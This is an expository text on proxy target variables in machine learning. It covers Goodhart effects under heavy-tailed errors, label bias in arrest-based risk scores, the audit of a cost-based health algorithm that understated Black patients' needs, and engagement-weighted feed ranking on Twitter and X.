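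Results collected after a model goes into use can also mislead. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die even if treated. Physicians withhold treatment, the patients die, and the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because it has not changed the distribution of outcomes. A hospital might mistake steady calibration for evidence that the model helps.

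### Selecting the highest scores

Random error causes trouble too when an organization selects people or products with extreme scores. Suppose that

Y = Y* + e

where Y* and e are independent, normally distributed and have a mean of zero. Then the expected value of the construct for someone with a proxy value of y is

E[Y* | Y = y] = y × var(Y*) / (var(Y*) + var(e))

The fraction is the slope of the best line for predicting Y* from Y, which is their covariance divided by the variance of Y. Since e is independent of Y*, the covariance is var(Y*). If Y* and e have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A candidate who scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be only 2 points above average on the construct, and the other 2 points are, on average, luck. The share due to luck grows in proportion to the score, so it is 5 points for a candidate who scores 10 above average.

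Under these assumptions, selecting the highest scores is disappointing but never harmful, because a higher y always means a higher expected Y*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves the formula and draws the same conclusion. But in its experiments on language models, the true score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, so there must have been some other fault.

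The formula changes if the error is related to the construct. For jointly normal terms, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, derive a slope of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is var(Y*), b is var(e) and c is their covariance. With a = 4 and b = 1, the slope is 0.80 if c is zero, 0.71 if c is 1, and 1.00 if c is −1. It becomes negative only when c is below −a. In that case the proxy falls as the construct rises across the whole population, and even a small sample with good measurements of Y* should expose the problem.

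Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, are more dangerous. For example, a single billing mistake might add $500,000 to a patient's costs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if such an error is independent of Y*, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of Y*, then E[Y* | Y ≥ t] approaches the plain average E[Y*] as the threshold t rises. Nearly everyone above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error, so selecting them is hardly better than picking people at random.

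Stricter selection can also do harm beyond a certain point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a construct that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rises, the average Y* of those selected increases at first and then drops sharply. The paper's rough warning for errors of this kind is that selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive when the proxy and the construct have a correlation of 0.99. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half. In another case, where the construct also has a heavy tail, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million. If the construct's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. So a high correlation isn't enough to show that a proxy is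 safe for picking out the top 1%, and an auditor would also need to know about the rarest errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's most striking example is a simulated recommendation system. Its proxy for user satisfaction was nearly right, but it underestimated how much past recommendations would change what users wanted. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the real satisfaction score. Yet the version that the proxy ranked highest had a real score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. This shows that a proxy can correlate well with the real score overall and still rank a terrible option first, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

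All these results concern selection by Y itself. An organization with a trained model selects by f(X) instead, and with enough data, f(X) is close to E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]. Training averages out only the errors that the features can't predict. The rest stay in the scores, and a model with more features may predict more of them.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available feature can make it worse when it learns from a proxy. Developers often include every feature because they assume that useless ones will do no harm.

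Let f₁ = E[Y | X] be a simple model and f₂ = E[Y | X, Z] a complex one that also uses the feature Z. Let d = f₂ − f₁, the amount by which Z moves each prediction. Their theorem is equivalent to this:

E[(f₂ − Y*)²] − E[(f₁ − Y*)²] = E[d²] − 2 E[Cov(d, Y* | X)]

The left side is the increase in squared error for the construct when Z is added. On the right, E[d²] is the amount by which Z reduces the squared error for the proxy. If d is unrelated to Y* among people with the same X, or moves in the opposite direction, the complex model loses at least as much accuracy on the construct as it gains on the proxy. Z helps only if the average covariance is more than half of E[d²].

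A simpler rule applies when Z is a single feature and the complex model is linear in it. Developers should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the construct, or the reverse.

The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Whom police arrest depends partly on where they concentrate their efforts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that this led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenses, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may well be more likely to be arrested. Adding the neighborhood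 to a model's inputs will then improve its predictions of arrest but move its estimate of offending in the wrong direction.

The researchers express this as a set of equations in which arrests depend on policing, offending and chance, and every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the strength of each link to 0.4. If neighborhood has no effect on offending, the equations in Zanger-Tishler's supplement (2024) imply these mean squared errors:

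| Prediction based on | Error for future arrests | Error for future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

A developer who tested these models on arrests would choose the last one, which predicts offending worse than giving everyone the same score. It also ranks people less accurately than past arrests alone, with a correlation of 0.03 between its predictions and future offending, compared with 0.16.

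The result depends on an assumption about behavior. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, with real data on later arrests but simulated data on later offending. Adding the level of policing made the predictions worse when the simulation assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and better when it assumed they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data can't show which assumption is true. They also prove in the supplement that extra features do no harm when the proxy differs from the construct only by independent noise.

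Similarly, in the hospital example, suppose the model knew each patient's number of conditions but not their group, and the groups were equal in size at every number of conditions. It would predict $1,750 per condition for everyone and admit patients from both groups at six conditions. Its cost predictions would be off by $250 per condition, but it would rank patients perfectly by need. In real patient data, too, a cost model that left out past costs and demographics identified more high-need patients than one that included them.

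*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found in experiments that biased labels made models more unfair when the features strongly revealed which group a person belonged to, and that removing such features could help. On two datasets whose features revealed little about group membership, even the most biased labels made no significant difference. Removing features is only a partial remedy, because the model still predicts the wrong quantity.

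### What auditors need besides the proxy

Two hospitals could have identical files that record costs but not the number of chronic conditions. At the first, group B patients cost $1,500 per condition and group A patients cost $2,000, as before. At the second, all patients cost $2,000 per condition, and group B patients have fewer conditions than at the first. Only the first hospital is treating group B unfairly, but any calculation from the features, predictions and costs will give the same result at both. An auditor therefore can't distinguish them with any test that uses only the proxy, including accuracy, calibration and error rates by group, however large the holdout set.

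An auditor therefore needs information beyond the proxy, such as other outcomes or physicians' ratings, which a hospital could compare with cost. The auditor can also use a record of past decisions to identify who has no label and who received treatment that may have changed the outcome.

An auditor can sometimes see that a proxy is wrong from how its label is defined, without running any test. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions built a tool to detect benefit fraud, with inaccuracies in claims as the proxy. Inaccuracies include honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, so a model could predict them perfectly and still flag people who find the forms confusing.

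Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test. Before anyone trains a model, reviewers can imagine one that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns they would still have. But they will find only the problems that at least one of them knows enough to suspect. The computer scientists working on pneumonia needed physicians to explain why asthma looked protective, so the reviewers should include people who know how the records were made.

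## Health care cost as a stand-in for health need

The example of a hospital that predicts cost to find need comes from a real case. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model in use at a large academic hospital. They had the model's scores and the patients' bills, diagnoses and laboratory results, all of which outside researchers seldom get for a commercial product. These records let them compare the proxy with other evidence of need.

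### The program and the score

The hospital ran a care management program for patients with complex health needs. Such programs pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments so that someone keeps track of all the care a patient receives. They are too expensive to offer to everyone.

The hospital chose patients using a model whose features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left out race. The target variable was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

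The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider the program. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools like this one to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

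### Why cost looked reasonable

Cost had several advantages as a target variable. Insurers already record it in dollars for every patient, and caring for sicker people generally costs more. One aim of the program was to reduce spending, so starting with the patients whose care would cost the most seemed natural.

The rest of the industry had reached the same view. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used models, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe directing care management to the patients with the highest predicted expenses as "a common strategy". A developer who chose a different target would probably have done worse in the Society's comparison.

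Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would do better to predict the costs that a care management program can avoid, such as those of emergency visits and hospital stays, than to predict total cost. A planned joint replacement produces a large bill, but a nurse who coordinates care can do little to prevent it. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programs do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden declines in health that lead to very expensive care, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

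Spending on expensive patients also tends to fall without any intervention. The 2025 commentary *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* analyzes records of 13.1 million people on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. In 2019, spending on the high-cost group, 0.64% of the sample, fell by 41.6%. The commentary attributes such declines to regression to the mean, meaning that an extreme year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A program that enrolled these people could therefore appear to save a lot of money even if it had no effect. A model that predicts next year's cost can allow for some of this decline, but it still ranks patients by spending.

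### What the audit found

The main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65.

The researchers compared the later costs and health of Black and white patients with the same score. They measured health by the number of active chronic conditions, and also by blood pressure and laboratory results. Help from the program could have distorted these measurements, but several checks ruled out a large effect.

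The model passed the test on cost because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar health care costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

The algorithm failed the test on health because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores. Using research on other patients, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

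Both results are possible because the hospital and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis, which suggests that they more often got treatment late.

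Lack of insurance can't explain why less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transportation, jobs and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The audit can't show how much each cause contributes, but cost understates Black patients' needs regardless of the cause.

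A reviewer who checked only whether Black patients were getting their share of places would have missed the problem and approved the score. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the score automatically identified. Their average cost was also higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540. Both the share and the cost were high because Black patients were sicker, averaging 1.90 chronic conditions compared with 1.20.

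The researchers simulated what share of patients above the threshold would be Black without the gap in health. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used the number of conditions each patient actually had, which a real model would have to predict, so 46.5% is a measure of the gap, not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

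### One model, three labels

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the other third. The models again excluded race and differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

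For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile and calculated how much of each outcome those patients accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
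| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on cost and the model trained on health conditions each do best at predicting their own label, so a team will prefer whichever model was trained on the label it uses for testing.

On any one outcome, the best and worst of the three models differ by only 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points, while the Black share of the top group varies by 12.6 points. The models' predictions were highly correlated because very sick people tend to have many conditions, many emergencies and large bills. The models presumably agreed on many of these patients and disagreed about people whose bills did not match their health, such as someone with several poorly treated illnesses who rarely sees a doctor.

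But the differences between the labels weren't limited to race. The top group of the conditions model accounted for 41% more of the chronic conditions than the top group of the cost model (14.8% compared with 10.5%). That measure would have given a developer a reason to question the cost label without any data on race, but the industry's comparison of models didn't include it.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Coots and colleagues similarly point out that a model of diabetes risk that learns only from doctors' diagnoses may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than 4.8 conditions to 3.8. The laboratory results measure severity more directly, but they too exist only for people who had the tests.

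*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later compared the three labels using AEq, a statistic based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed significantly when the label was either kind of cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed with all three labels.

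### How much doctors corrected the score

Doctors knew their patients and had a say in enrollment, so they could have made up for the score's faults. To find out whether they did, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by other rules.

| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
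| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second and third rules keep the real enrollment rate at each score and change only who gets in. Actual enrollment barely differed from the random draw in the share of Black patients or the amount of illness. The small difference in the Black share could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Choosing by predicted conditions would have found nearly twice as much illness among patients with the same scores.

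The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Enrollment also depended on a patient's clinic, continuous insurance coverage and living outside a nursing home. A doctor may have had good reasons to prefer a patient with two badly managed conditions to one with five stable ones. Still, the hospital could not assume that a doctor's review would correct a poor choice of target, because the doctors saw a list already selected by cost score, which excluded people below the 55th percentile.

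### How the manufacturer responded

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, features and training process, but replaced the future cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess in chronic conditions fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because little else had changed. But a model whose label includes health will naturally do better when success is measured by the number of chronic conditions. The figure also comes from a test on existing records, not from a program that had enrolled patients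 with the new score. At the time of publication, the researchers were working with the company, without pay, on a version for future use.

Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, made the product, which was called Impact Pro. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but publicly called their conclusion "misleading", arguing that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide the selection of patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrollment figures are strong evidence against this argument, at least for the hospital in the study.

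An Optum spokesperson later said, according to Massive Science, that the study had "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction tool because one health system had used it incorrectly. Optum's earlier statement accepted that the score should play some part in choosing patients, so the two statements are compatible only if Optum objected to relying on the score too heavily. A target record that named the intended use could have shown what the health system had been told.

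Other products had the same problem. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020) summarizes an investigation by the news site STAT, which found similar bias in several algorithms at hospitals across the country. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of health care organizations and reports that models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. These organizations had sought or accepted help with bias, so they may not be typical. The playbook's worked example begins with a manager who calls a model a "risk engine" and is confused when someone asks which variable it predicts. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost.

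### A label taken from patients

A different label can also reveal a need that the usual measure misses. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan pairs the cost audit with a 2021 study of knee pain by a team that included him and Obermeyer.

Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. This led many researchers to look for causes outside the knee, such as stress. Radiologists usually grade the X-rays on a scale that doctors developed decades ago with white British patients.

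The team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray images to predict each patient's own pain score rather than the radiologists' grades, the more obvious target. A model trained to reproduce the grades would also reproduce any omissions in the grades. The team tested the network on 1,295 patients whose images were not used in training.

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Some of the additional pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the grades leave out, although the researchers could not identify it.

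Reported pain is also an imperfect label, since stress and sleep can affect it. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could not learn causes that leave no trace in the image. The team also checked that the network was not simply detecting a patient's race and predicting pain from that. Even within racial groups, it predicted pain better than the grades did.

The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the choice of label. When the team trained the network without any Black patients, its predictions accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients averaged 4.9 times as much. A hospital that switched to a better label but trained on too narrow a group of patients would lose a good part of the benefit.

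The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. A team with a strict accuracy cutoff might have dropped the project. Yet the choice of measure could affect who gets surgery, because doctors are more likely to operate on knees with severe grades. In a simulation that defined severe disease by the network's predictions, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for a replacement rose from 11% to 22%. The study did not follow patients through such decisions.

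The labels in the two cases failed for different reasons. Cost depends on how the health system treats people, so it was lower for people who got less care. The X-ray grade was an expert judgment about the body, but it left out something patients could feel. In both cases, the better label was already in the researchers' data, but someone had to think of using it.

### Cost-trained scores in 2025 and 2026

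Developers still build models to predict cost, often for purposes where cost is the right target. Medicare, for example, pays private insurance plans more for members who are likely to need expensive care, a practice called risk adjustment. The payment is supposed to match the cost, so the payer wants to predict cost itself. The same kind of score causes problems when a hospital or insurer uses it to decide who gets extra care, because cost then stands in for health need.

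Whether a more accurate cost model is an improvement depends on how it is used. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presents Franklin, a model that predicts costs much more accurately than HCC, Medicare's current system. Franklin puts 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under HCC. For Hispanic beneficiaries, the share rises from 12.2% to 22.9%. Franklin's figure for Black beneficiaries is close to the 16.0% whose actual spending was in the lowest tenth. This accuracy is an improvement for setting payments, but if a hospital used the scores to allocate places in a care program, Franklin would give the lowest priority to many more Black and Hispanic patients than HCC would.

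Some researchers try to make cost models fairer while keeping cost as the target. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims for more accurate and equitable predictions across groups, especially for patients with high needs, to address disparities in care. That can prevent a payer from underestimating what some groups cost, but Optum's model was already about equally accurate at predicting cost for Black and white patients.

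Cost also remains a common way to judge new tools. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on an AI risk score that draws on written notes as well as laboratory results and records of care. Part of the case for it was that members in its high-risk group cost an average of $31,078 a year, compared with $22,219 for the group that Medicare's model picked out. This shows that the new score is better at finding expensive people, but it doesn't show whether they are also the people a nurse could help most.

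Bacaj (2026), in *Finding the Right Five Percent*, writes that many approaches to sorting patients by risk emphasize their past use of care. Bacaj runs a business that sells an alternative, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it fits the other evidence. None of these sources shows what proportion of US hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost.

Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells risk models, tested them for racial bias with measures similar to those in the audit. Its models do not use past costs as features, because a patient's high costs may have come from poor care rather than illness. Leaving out such features can help, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found, but it does not change the target.

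Regulators have mostly asked companies to account for their models without telling them what to predict. Soon after the audit appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). More recently, state insurance regulators drew up a model bulletin on AI, which 13 jurisdictions had adopted by August 2024 (Willkie, *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance*, 2024). It requires insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems and lists documents that an examiner may request.

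Medicare also plans to use AI in risk adjustment. Arcadia, a health data company, notes that Medicare has not yet published details about the model's training data or how it will validate the model. The stated objective is again to predict the cost of a patient's care. That is a sensible target for payments, but hospitals and insurers will also have the scores available when they next choose patients for a care program.

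## Engagement as a stand-in for user satisfaction

Social media companies want people to be satisfied with their feeds, but they have no direct record of satisfaction. They do have records of engagement, which includes clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking at posts. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. Because engagement covers dozens of actions, a company also has to decide how much each one counts.

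### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens a feed, the platform's software gathers candidate posts and scores them. On X (formerly Twitter), there are a few thousand candidates, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code that X published in August 2026. A model makes about sixty predictions for each one, most of them the chance that this user will take a particular action, such as liking the post or reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

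score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The posts with the highest scores go at the top of the feed, after adjustments such as one that stops a single author from filling it.

In an invented example with only two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and the company is choosing the weight of a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
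| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Post B comes first if the reply weight is 10, post A comes first if it is 3, and they tie if it is 5. The predictions are the same in each case and could be perfectly accurate.

The weights are therefore part of the target. In the notation used earlier, U is the set of recorded actions and g is their weighted sum, so Y = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the score is a prediction of Y. As with any choice of g, engineers can use holdout data to test the predictions but not the weights. They can change a weight without retraining any model, so a review done only before training would miss the change.

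Companies want to find the weights that keep the most users coming back over the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports no consensus on how to do this among 18 experts at a workshop, mostly from seven major platforms. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Records of past behavior are more plentiful, but people who reply a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

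Outsiders rarely see the weights, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to its public code on August 13, 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted chances, not counts of past actions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, although many people concluded that it did. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to matter. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.02.

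The weights also change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, who follows each release of the code, lists five successive values for "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so these values alone don't show whether the penalty became tougher. The weight of a like also rose, to 0.708. If the August figures applied at the same time, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. It grew relative to the weight of a reply between people who follow each other, which stayed at 20. A reviewer would need to see all the weights together to know what such a change does.

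### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. For their preregistered study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which reflect the person's own choices but no prediction of engagement.

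Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported their own emotions, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to political opponents and how the tweet made them feel about the other side. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the ranked and chronological tweets.

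| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back.

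Users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. If the company judged its ranking by time spent, it would have approved a selection of political tweets that its users liked less than the chronological one.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten from the twenty or so available. The tweets in this timeline were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

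But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Likewise, the timeline was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different from those under engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, readers saw far fewer hostile tweets and did not see more from their own side, so better variants may exist.

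The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement. It also used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict for nearly every post. The main comparison is stronger evidence, though it covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months, so the feelings people reported right after reading may not last.

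### Replies and declared values on X

In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined why engagement and stated preferences diverge. They recruited 715 active users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. The researchers then used a language model trained on human ratings to label each post in participants' feeds with the values it expressed.

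The researchers compared the posts available from accounts people followed with those X promoted to the "For You" feed. X tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature. The researchers compared these patterns with people's own values using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in reverse order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

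Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 for both parties, but the other results differed by party.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

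Across all users, the correlation for promoted posts was weak, at −0.15. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of this. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply in order to argue, the model learns to show them more posts they will argue with. In a Fast Company Middle East article, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers call the weight on replies "the smoking gun". In their paper, they are more careful and say this explanation still has to be tested in an experiment. The analysis of participants' behavior covers 961 actions by 149 people, so it probably includes only about 65 replies. The weights may also have changed between 2023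 and the autumn of 2024.

X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies and said that it no longer did. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that provoke anger) and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. Bier's admission supports the researchers' explanation better than their 65 or so replies do.

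Bier also said that a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude the month before. That reduction is Bier's own figure. The boost is smaller than it sounds, because the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. It applies only to original posts by people who follow each other. Elsewhere a reply still counted ten times as much as a like. The change is still sensible, because a reply to a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation than a reply to a stranger. X kept replies in its target but made their weight depend on what they probably mean.

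Ranking directly by values would produce a very different feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users choose which values to favor and found almost no relation between the resulting order and the engagement order (an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1). The value ranking wouldn't necessarily satisfy people more, since someone may enjoy a friend's holiday photo or a football score that expresses none of the 19 values. Epstein also told 404 Media that feeds built on values could become echo chambers, much like the stated preference timeline in the Twitter study.

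### What happened when platforms used other signals

Platforms already combine engagement with other signals when they rank posts. Some of these signals are quality scores, which rate a post the same for every viewer and come from paid raters, trained models or simple rules. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public evidence on several ranking changes, including one to the kind of engagement that YouTube counted.

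| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as its objective (2012) | Clicks fell | More users kept coming back |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was rising after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a test group | Views of posts were up about 0.4% after one month | The group was less active after two years |

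In all three cases, the early result was misleading. A company that judged these changes after two weeks would have kept the clickbait. However, the YouTube results come from an employee's accounts of changes that succeeded, and companies have less reason to publicize quality scores that lost them users and brought no later benefit.

Other signals come from surveys that ask about a single post, for example whether it was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them. The platforms survey users about only a small fraction of views, so they train models to predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported that these predictions typically correlate with actual answers at only about 0.2. The predictions can still be useful. When Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation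 fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

The wording of a survey is also a choice of proxy. People often give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Some workshop participants described testing wordings to find ones that agreed with the company's existing quality scores. Former employees of Facebook have said that the company chose "good for the world" partly for this reason. Answers to a question chosen this way aren't independent evidence that the quality scores are right.

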